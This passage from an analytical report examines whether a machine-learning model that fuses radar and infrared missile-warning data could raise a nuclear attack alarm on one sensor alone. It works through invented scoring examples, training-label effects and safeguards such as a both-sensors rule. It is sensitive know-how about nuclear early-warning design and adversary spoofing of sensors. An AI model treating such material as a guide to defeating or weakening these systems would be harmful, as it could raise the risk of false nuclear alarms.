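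The timeline also shows that the president could learn of an attack, and join a conference about it, on infrared evidence alone, before any radar confirmation. That is hard to reconcile with the account by Saltini and colleagues, in which the US system issues an alert only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat, unless they mean a later and more formal alert. The two-sensor requirement clearly applies to launching missiles on warning, but it may not apply to every earlier step.

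Waiting for the radars leaves the president little time to decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best to weigh the options between confirming that an attack is real and the last moment to launch. Wright and Fetter's timeline allows up to seven minutes. Relying on radar alone would leave less time, since the early US warning radars gave only about fifteen minutes' notice of an attack, according to the National Security Archive.

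Waiting for radar confirmation is even harder when a weapon flies on a low trajectory. Wright and Fetter calculate that a weapon orbiting at 120 kilometres would come within radar range at perhaps 1,000 kilometres, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 for a missile on a typical path. In their timeline, radar confirmation would then come five minutes before impact instead of twenty. They conclude that late radar detection would limit how early the United States could order a launch. It would also increase the temptation to act on a confident score based on infrared alone.

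### The operational case for fusion

*A Modified Bayesian Framework for Multi-Sensor Target Tracking with Out-of-Sequence-Measurements* describes the differing weaknesses that give engineers good reason to combine radar and infrared sensors. Radar measures distance precisely but direction more coarsely, and an enemy can jam it. Infrared sensors measure direction more precisely and are immune to radio jamming, but the atmosphere can limit their range.

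Richter and Tom list the main benefits as less noise, continued operation when one sensor fails, and faster detection and response. A simple calculation illustrates how large the first benefit can be, and its drawback. Suppose that infrared and radar readings each average 0 when nothing is happening and 5 in an attack, with independent random noise of standard deviation 1. Three alarm rules are each set to give one false alarm per million judgements in normal operation. In the last column, a fault has fixed the infrared reading at 10 when there is no attack.

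| Alarm rule | Alarm threshold | Attacks missed | Chance of a false alarm during the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared alone | 4.75 | 40% | 100% |
| Sum of both readings | 6.72 | 1.0% | over 99.9% |
| Both required | 3.09 for each sensor | 5.5% | 0.1% |

The sum misses less than a fifth as many attacks as the both-required rule, because a strong reading from one sensor can make up for a weak one from the other. During the fault, this also makes a false alarm almost certain. Richter and Tom describe dual phenomenology as deliberately giving up some of the advantages of fusion to gain a second, distinct way of identifying a missile.

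Tolerating sensor failure involves a similar trade-off. If the radar in this example fails and reads 0, the both-required rule can never raise an alarm. The sum rule catches only about 4% of attacks, unless the system detects the failure and lowers the threshold to 4.75, in which case it catches 60%. Operators would then need to know that the alarm depends on infrared alone.

The case for speed is less certain. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI could recognise patterns faster than people and so give leaders more time to decide, but also that there is little data from nuclear crises to train it on. This argument rests on an analyst's reasoning rather than measurements. Faster processing also would not let a radar detect a warhead before it rises above the radar's horizon.

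### Fusion and confirmation in China

The US Defense Department reports that China operates both large warning radars and infrared satellites, so it has the sensors for two-sensor confirmation. But Richter and Tom judge that China probably does not require such confirmation. They cite a study by researchers associated with a missile test complex at Korla, in Xinjiang, which aimed to make missile detection faster and more automatic by fusing sensor data. They also cite two studies from 2017 and 2018 that combine several sensors' measurements of a missile's characteristics into one output.

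One concern about fusion is that a fused verdict can hide which sensor supports it. There is also wider evidence about priorities. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missing real events, an emphasis US military analysts did not share.

Richter and Tom are careful about how far this goes. They state that fusing data does not necessarily mean that China has no two-sensor requirement, and that nobody can judge the matter with high confidence from outside. They name three signs that would point to such a requirement:

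- Fused outputs only advise or support, and do not form the basis for nuclear use.
- Separate algorithms assess the data from each type of sensor.
- Leaders and political writers discuss the risk of false alarms more.

They find few of these signs in Chinese journals and public discussion. That is weak evidence, because technical journals are a poor place to look for secret command procedures. The US instruction became public only through a freedom-of-information request, seven years after Strategic Command issued it.

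The Chinese studies show an interest in fused verdicts, but they do not show how China would decide that it was under attack. The United States has long required both radar and infrared sensors to confirm an attack. *Sensor fusion for boost phase interception of ballistic missiles*, a thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, nevertheless combines radar with space-based infrared data, so research on fusion can evidently coexist with a two-sensor rule.

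### What the published models do

The 2017 study that Richter and Tom cite, *TemporalSpatial Sequential Fusion Recognition Method of Ballistic Missile Target*, is by Li, Zhou and colleagues at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy, a military unit and a university college. It combines a neural network, which takes several features from several sensors, with fuzzy logic, which handles degrees of membership in a category instead of a plain yes or no. The method then merges each result with the next one in time and stops when the combined result reaches a recognition threshold.

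The abstract reports that an experiment confirmed the method is effective and resists noise, but it does not name the sensors or mention a test of what each contributed. If anyone applied the method to missile warning, where infrared data arrive first, strong infrared evidence could take the result past the stopping threshold before the radars had detected anything.

*A new method of ballistic mission target recognition* (Li, Zhou and Lin, 2015), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, shows more about disagreement between sensors, although it uses a set of rules instead of a trained network. The method is meant to distinguish real warheads from decoys using five sources. Each source divides its belief among "warhead", "decoy" and "other". Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine these beliefs, here amounts to multiplying the five figures for each answer and rescaling the products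 to add up to 1.

In one of their invented examples, a system that distinguishes friendly from hostile objects gives no support at all to "warhead":

| Source | Warhead | Decoy | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air surveillance radar | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Friend-or-foe identification | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Airborne warning radar | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Receiver for enemy radio signals | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
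| Photoelectric sensor | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Combined by Dempster's rule | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Combined by the new method | 0.971 | 0.001 | 0.028 |

Dempster's rule multiplies the sources' scores, so if one source gives a hypothesis zero, the combined score is also zero. Li and colleagues treat this as a paradox to be fixed. Their method sets the conflicting source aside and combines the other four, which gives "warhead" a score of 0.869. It then replaces the conflicting reading with an assessment from a store of expert knowledge, which in this example gives "warhead" 0.75. Combining the two produces 0.971. The fused score is therefore higher than the score from the four agreeing sources alone, even though the fifth source gave "warhead" zero.

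This may be sensible for missile defence, where an attack is already under way and mistaking a warhead for a decoy could be disastrous. But when the task is to confirm an attack, a conflicting reading from one sensor type should stop the process. If the photoelectric sensor had given the same conflicting reading and the expert assessment had been the same, the result would again have been 0.971. An operator who received only that number would not know that the one optical sensor had found no warhead.

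Other models also reduce the influence of a source that disagrees. *Integrated Target Discrimination Model in Missile Defense System* weights each source by its reliability and agreement with the rest. In simulations it suppressed isolated odd results, which the abstract presents as fault tolerance. *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase* (2022) weights sensors by the reliability of their features, but all the sensors are radars.

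The sensors in the naval thesis are closer to the pair this report considers. The thesis simulates a missile during the boost phase and compares four ways to merge radar and infrared outputs: a plain average, a weighted average, a Kalman filter (which repeatedly updates an estimate as measurements arrive) and a Bayesian method. It aims to locate a missile more accurately rather than to decide whether one is present. None of the four methods is a neural network, so the learning problems described in earlier sections don't arise.

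Only one of these projects reports using AI on real data from both sensor types. *Data Fusion for Space Object Classification using Human-Quality Artificial Intelligence*, from the software company Stottler Henke, describes a system that extracts features from infrared and radar images of missile-defence targets and infers which object they belong to. The company claims better performance than other systems using the same data, but its description doesn't give separate results for each sensor. "Human-quality reasoning" about physical features also sounds more like a rule-based program than a jointly trained network.

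There is no known published test for modality dominance in any radar-infrared missile-warning model. The published work also does not establish that a model suitable for such a test exists.

### Machine learning in systems now in use

Official descriptions of deployed US systems confirm that they perform some automatic fusion. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, lists an element that combines observations from infrared satellites into reports of missile events and tracks, and sends them to the command system for missile defence. This element fuses infrared data with other infrared data, not with radar. DOT&E does not say whether the element uses machine learning, and its description concerns missile defence, not the decision to retaliate.

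AI supports sensor fusion elsewhere in the US military. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026) cites the Maven Smart System, which fuses sensor data, detects and tracks objects, and helps commanders make decisions. Maven shows that the US military is willing to give commanders such tools, although it is not a missile-warning system.

Most statements about missile warning itself are about the future. Sandhoo, a specialist quoted in ISS Tracker's *Countering missile threats left of launch* (2026), expects fast processing that combines AI, human intelligence and physics models to be critical once agencies have data on a possible missile threat. He does not describe a fused radar-infrared classifier. Hayes writes that AI applications "no doubt" supplement the present US warning system, but this is a supposition, and he names no specific applications.

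The lack of public evidence is only a weak sign that no fused warning model exists, because a government that had trained one would have little reason to announce it and even less to publish its weaknesses. It also gives no assurance that anyone has checked such a model for dependence on a single sensor.

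## Whether a fused warning model could decide on one sensor

No published test answers this question, so the worry rests on an inference with five premises:

1. Nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train and test a fused model on other launches and on simulations.
2. In those data, infrared and radar mostly agree about whether a missile is coming.
3. Training on inputs that agree tends to produce a model that relies on one of them.
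4. Ordinary test scores would not reveal this.
5. People who received a high score would assume that both sensor types had detected an attack.

If all five premises hold, a fault in one type of sensor could set off an alarm that people wrongly believe two types have confirmed. Some of the premises are stronger than others, and the third is wrong in its simplest form.

### A worked example of the fault

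Suppose that each sensor type reports 1 if it detects an attack and 0 if it does not. A model calculates

score = −6 + 9 × infrared + 2 × radar

and converts the score into a probability of attack with the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)). It raises an alarm if the probability is above 0.9.

When both sensors report an attack, the score is 5 and the probability is 0.993. When only infrared does, the score is 3 and the probability is 0.953, which is still enough for an alarm. When only radar does, the probability is 0.018. The model is right in every case where the sensors agree. A radar report raises the probability but never changes the decision.

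Now suppose that each sensor independently reports a nonexistent attack once in 1,000 checks. A rule that requires both sensors to report an attack gives a false alarm only when both are wrong at once, which happens once in a million checks. This model gives a false alarm whenever the infrared sensor is wrong, or once in 1,000 checks. At one check a minute, the rule gives a false alarm roughly every two years, while the model gives more than one a day. The error rates are invented, and real ones may be far lower, but a model like this always loses all the protection that the second sensor was meant to add.

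An engineer who noticed the lopsided weights might rebalance them:

score = −3 + 6 × infrared + 6 × radar.

The sensors now have equal influence, but either one alone gives a score of 3 and a probability of 0.953. The model therefore gives a false alarm whenever either sensor errs. This happens in about 2 of every 1,000 checks, double the rate of the lopsided version.

Balance describes how much each sensor influences the score. Confirmation is a condition on the alarm, that neither sensor can cause it without the other. Lowering the constant to −9 meets that condition with the same weights:

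| Score | Neither sensor | Infrared alone | Radar alone | Both | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 + 9 × infrared + 2 × radar | 0.002 | 0.953 | 0.018 | 0.993 | 1 in 1,000 |
| −3 + 6 × infrared + 6 × radar | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.9999 | 2 in 1,000 |
| −9 + 6 × infrared + 6 × radar | 0.0001 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 1 in a million |

Confirmation does not need balance either. A score of −12 + 9 × infrared + 6 × radar favours infrared and still requires both.

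The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the sensors err independently. If one in a hundred of each sensor's false reports had a cause that also fooled the other sensor, the rule requiring both sensors would give about 11 false alarms per million checks. That cause could be deliberate, and *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) considers an adversary that feeds a convincing false signal into several warning systems at once.

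### Real launches and simulated attacks

In a debate covered in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led a Defense Department group on autonomous weapons policy, asked, "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" Falcone and colleagues extend the point to missile launches in general. They expect developers to make up for the missing data with simulations, which depend on intelligence about other countries' missiles. A model trained too closely on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one.

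Launches are less rare than this suggests. *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* (Grim, 2025) reports that the Space Force's missile-warning unit tracked thousands of them in two years, along with tens of thousands of infrared events. Hayes says six to 20 missiles are typical of a quiet shift at the unit's base in Colorado, and that hundreds may fly in a day during a war. A model that only had to recognise a launch could learn from plenty of real examples.

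But these examples help much more with infrared than with radar. Many of the recent launches were Iranian missiles aimed at targets in the Middle East, and the radars guarding North America could not have tracked them. The first premise therefore holds in a narrower form, because a developer would have many real infrared recordings but few matching radar tracks, and no data from either sensor on an attack on the United States.

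*Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* notes that infrared detectors trained only on synthetic images often do worse on real ones. The 2026 study therefore trains its detector mainly on synthetic scenes, then adjusts it with a small amount of real data. In missile warning, the real data would be mostly infrared recordings, so this adjustment could strengthen the model's reliance on infrared.

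### How often the sensors would disagree

Researchers who lack paired recordings sometimes make the pairs themselves. *Robust Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion* (2019) used real images from a telescopic camera but had no radar measurements from the same moments, so it simulated the radar signals and matched each second of signal to two images. A missile-warning simulator would probably create pairs in a similar way, generating both the plume and the radar track from one simulated missile. The sensors would then contradict each other only if somebody programmed a fault.

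Some training methods also directly reward agreement between inputs. *Recognition of Ballistic Targets by Fusing Micro-Motion Features with Networks* describes a network that receives two records of a target's motion, one of range and one of frequency, and is trained to make the features from each as informative as possible about the other. This is a reasonable way to recognise a target, but if applied to infrared and radar, it would favour what the sensors have in common over signs that one of them is wrong.

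Real data include cases where the sensors disagree, because the satellites also detect wildfires and aircraft afterburners, which produce no radar track of a missile. But a model learns to use radar from these events only if they look like missile plumes. If the infrared encoder can recognise a wildfire by itself, radar has no error to correct. The valuable examples are convincing false alarms like the Soviet one of 1983, and there are few of them. Hayes cites US figures from around the early 1980s in which only six events led to a threat assessment conference.

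Timing creates a far more common kind of disagreement. Infrared satellites detect a missile several minutes before the radars can, so every attack in the training data would begin with a period when only infrared detects the missile. The second premise therefore needs a qualification, because although the sensors mostly agree in the end, they disagree at the start of every attack.

### How labels determine which sensor decides

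Suppose that the invented model's constant and both weights start at zero, and that its training set contains only cases in which the sensors agree, half of them attacks. The two inputs are then identical, so gradient descent gives them equal weights. After long training, the model's probability of an attack when only one sensor signals one settles at about 0.59. That is below the alarm threshold of 0.9, so the model requires both sensors, even though it was never trained on a case in which they disagreed. With a threshold of 0.5, either sensor would be enough to raise the alarm.

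Training only on cases where the sensors agree therefore does not produce the fault in this model. The model's answer when they disagree then depends on chance features of the set-up, such as the threshold and the share of attacks in the data. If the training set also includes disagreements, the answer depends instead on how engineers label them. The middle column gives the proportions that the constant, the infrared weight and the radar weight approach as training continues.

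| Cases added to those in which the sensors agree | Constant : infrared : radar | What sets off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 : 1 : 1 | Both together |
| Infrared alone, labelled "attack" | −1 : 2 : 0 | Infrared |
| Infrared alone, labelled "no attack" | −1 : 0 : 2 | Radar |
| Each sensor alone, labelled "attack" | −1 : 2 : 2 | Either |
| Each sensor alone, labelled "no attack" | −3 : 2 : 2 | Both together |

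Staggered detection is the most likely source of the fault, even though it means the sensors are not redundant and so might seem to count against the inference. Labelling recordings "attack" from liftoff rewards the model for relying on infrared.

Labeling a missile only after the radars have also detected it just makes radar the dominant sensor instead of infrared. Every radar report in such training data follows an infrared detection, so the radar report alone predicts the label perfectly. A radar fault like the Soviet one of 1978 would then be enough to set off the alarm. For the model to learn that it needs both sensors, the training data must also include false reports from radar alone.

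Random removal of a sensor during training, if those cases keep the label "attack", produces the balanced model that alarms on either sensor.

The encoders in real networks make even the equal split between agreeing inputs easy to upset. In the linear analysis described earlier, the delay in learning a second input grows without limit as its correlation with the first approaches 1. The third premise should therefore be narrower. Training data in which one sensor always reports first tend to produce a model that relies on a single sensor, while data in which the sensors always agree may or may not do so.

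### Separate encoders and early fusion

A developer could avoid joint training. Zhang and Jiang (2009) describe a target recogniser that uses a neural network for infrared images and fuzzy reasoning for radar, then combines the two results with Dempster–Shafer theory. Neither part can weaken the other's training, because they don't share an error signal.

The combined number can still rest on one sensor. In this theory, a source may assign part of its belief to "don't know". Suppose the infrared recogniser assigns 0.99 to "attack" and 0.01 to "don't know", while the radar recogniser, having found nothing, assigns 0.6 to "no attack" and 0.4 to "don't know". The standard rule discards the contradictory combination of "attack" with "no attack" and rescales the rest. "Attack" keeps 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 out of a remaining 0.406, so the fused belief in an attack is 0.975, even though the radar evidence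 favoured "no attack".

Early fusion is a better answer because it nearly removes the delay in linear networks, but a model that learns from both sensors can still raise an alarm on one. The one-layer model above has no encoders to cause a delay, yet three of its five training sets produced an alarm that one sensor could set off. Early fusion would also be awkward here, because infrared images and radar tracks have different formats and arrive minutes apart.

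### What test scores would show

The fourth premise is the strongest. All three models in the worked example are 100% accurate when the sensors agree. A test set from the same simulator as the training set would contain the same staggered detections with the same labels, so a model that had learned to rely on infrared would get those right too. The removal and shuffling tests described earlier could expose the fault if somebody ran them.

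In *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) start from the principle that a model should not become more confident when it loses a modality, but they found that several kinds of multimodal classifier often did. The modality that caused the overconfidence varied from example to example, and in one case the violations split 53% to 47% between the two modalities. A warning model could likewise base its decision on infrared in some scenarios and on radar in others, and an average measure of reliance would make it look balanced.

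Ma and colleagues propose a training penalty for each example:

penalty = the larger of 0 and (confidence with fewer modalities − confidence with more).

This improves the reliability of a model's confidence, but it would not correct the infrared-dominated warning model. During an attack, that model is 99.3% confident that there is one when it has both sensors. Setting radar to zero lowers its confidence to 95.3%, and setting infrared to zero makes it 98.2% confident that there is no attack. The penalty is zero because neither of these confidences is higher than 99.3%. Confirmation has a stricter requirement, because the probability of an attack must fall below the alarm threshold whenever either sensor stops reporting one.

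### How people would read the score

The evidence for the fifth premise is mostly expert argument. Falcone and colleagues write that operators tend to overestimate a system's accuracy, particularly when they are further from the original data. An operator who reads a radar display judges whether a missile is there, whereas an algorithm may report only whether an attack is in progress.

The rarity of attacks makes the problem worse. A program that output "no attack" every minute would be useless, but it would be right 525,600 times in a row in a normal year. Falcone and colleagues expect such a record to convince operators that a system is more accurate than it is. Scharre likewise warned that good peacetime performance could lead people to stop checking a model that then failed in a crisis.

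Official incentives could also encourage people to treat a fused score as confirmation. Saltini and colleagues expect AI fusion to reduce false positives and speed up the confirmation of threats. Strategic Command's measures of warning performance are redacted, but Hayes suggests that they include the time it takes to obtain dual phenomenology. If a high fused score counted as dual phenomenology, a model that relied on infrared would appear to perform very well on that measure, because it would produce the score several minutes before the radars detected anything.

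Official US documents, on the other hand, clearly distinguish the two sources. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) specifies that they are independent. In a 2022 directive, Space Operations Command calls the infrared satellites and ground radars "separate and distinct systems" and states that neither can provide "unambiguous strategic warning" alone. Crews working under that directive have good reason to ask which sensors a single number is based on.

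Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who argued for AI in the same debate as Scharre, wanted computers to speed up pattern recognition and leave judgement to people. That division of labour works only if people can see which sensors support the result. This premise is plausible but untested, because no known experiment has had warning crews interpret fused scores.

### When one sensor is enough for a correct answer

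A correctly trained model could also pass the threshold on one sensor. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) shows that the best way to combine yes-or-no reports from several sensors is a weighted sum, with larger weights for more reliable sensors. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) calls this the Chair–Varshney rule and notes that it is optimal only if the error rates are known and the sensors err independently given the true situation.

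Suppose that each sensor gives a false report once in 1,000 checks, that infrared misses 1% of attacks and that radar misses 10%. An infrared report is 0.99 ÷ 0.001 = 990 times as likely during an attack as at other times. Silence from radar is about a tenth as likely (0.1 ÷ 0.999). Together they multiply the odds of an attack by about 99. What that means depends on how likely an attack was beforehand:

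| Chance of an attack before the reports | Chance if only infrared reports one | Chance if both do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | over 99.99% |

In a training set where half of the examples are attacks, the correct probability of an attack based on infrared alone is 99%. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack before any sensor reading might seem to be one in ten, the correct probability is 92%, which is still above the alarm threshold. A model that assigned these probabilities would be well calibrated, meaning that attacks would be under way in 92% of the cases to which it assigned a probability of 92%. In ordinary peacetime, the chance of an attack would be slightly below half even if both sensors indicated one.

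Requiring two sensor types is therefore a policy that training a model for accuracy will not produce. One reason for the policy is that nobody can be sure of the error rates, and a second sensor protects against mistakes the model's designers did not anticipate. If unusual lighting raised infrared's false-report rate from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the true chance in the crisis example would be about 10%, but a model using the old rate would still output 92%.

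### Comparing the safeguards

Developers could test the model on cases where radar and infrared disagree, show operators a separate verdict from each sensor type, or add a rule outside the model that requires both sensor types to support a warning.

Tests on disagreeing inputs take the least effort, and they delay no real warning. If a model raised no alarm in about 3,000 independent cases with a report from only one sensor, testers could be 95% confident that it raises an alarm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such cases. But the result applies only to the kinds of disagreement they tried. The model with the score −9 + 6 × infrared + 6 × radar passes every test with yes-or-no inputs. If it received signal strengths, an infrared reading twice the normal level would give a probability of 0.953 with no radar signal. Developers would also have to repeat the tests after each retraining, since random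 starting weights can change which sensor dominates.

A separate verdict from each sensor would let operators notice a one-sensor alarm as it happened. Richter and Tom count separate verdicts among the signs of a two-sensor requirement. The display would have to distinguish a radar that has found nothing from one that could not yet have detected the missile. Three minutes after launch, the lack of a radar detection means very little, but by the time the missile should have come into view, it is strong evidence against an attack.

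The main drawback of separate sensor verdicts is the time and attention they take. In a fictional scenario by Falcone and colleagues, an operator has less than two minutes to evaluate and report a warning. Separate verdicts also do not stop an alarm, and an operator in a hurry may look only at the fused score.

A both-required rule outside the model, with its own infrared and radar detectors, does stop it, whatever the fused score. The price is that a miss by one sensor becomes a miss by the whole system, as *Average Error Probability in Wireless Sensor Networks with Imperfect Sensing and Communication* (2015) sets out. With the same error rates as before:

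| Rule | False alarms per million checks | Attacks missed | Earliest alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared decides | 1,000 | 1% | When infrared detects the missile |
| Either is enough | 1,999 | 0.1% | When the first sensor does |
| Both required | 1 | 10.9% | When the second sensor does |

The 10.9% figure overstates the danger in a large attack, because a radar that misses one missile in ten is very unlikely to miss all of a hundred. The bigger risk is that the radars fail altogether. A separate "infrared only" warning would cover that case without being mistaken for confirmation.

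Additional sensors would also reduce the misses if the rule required any two of three to report a missile. But the two would have to be different types of sensor, because two radars could satisfy the rule by making the same mistake.

Of the three safeguards, only the outside rule guarantees two detections, and the detectors must still be independent. Suppose an infrared detection made the radar detector more sensitive, to help it find the missile, and this raised the radar's false reports to one in 100. False alarms would then rise from one to ten per million checks. The fused model could still help track missiles or estimate where they would land, as long as its score could not replace either detection.

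Delay is the hardest drawback to reduce, and it matters most if leaders must decide before the warheads land. Falcone and colleagues support a proposal by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who commanded North American air defence, to let the president order a delayed strike that could be cancelled if the warning proved false. Waiting for the radars would then do much less harm, provided that the president trusted forces to carry out the order after an attack, and that communications survived long enough to cancel it after a false alarm.
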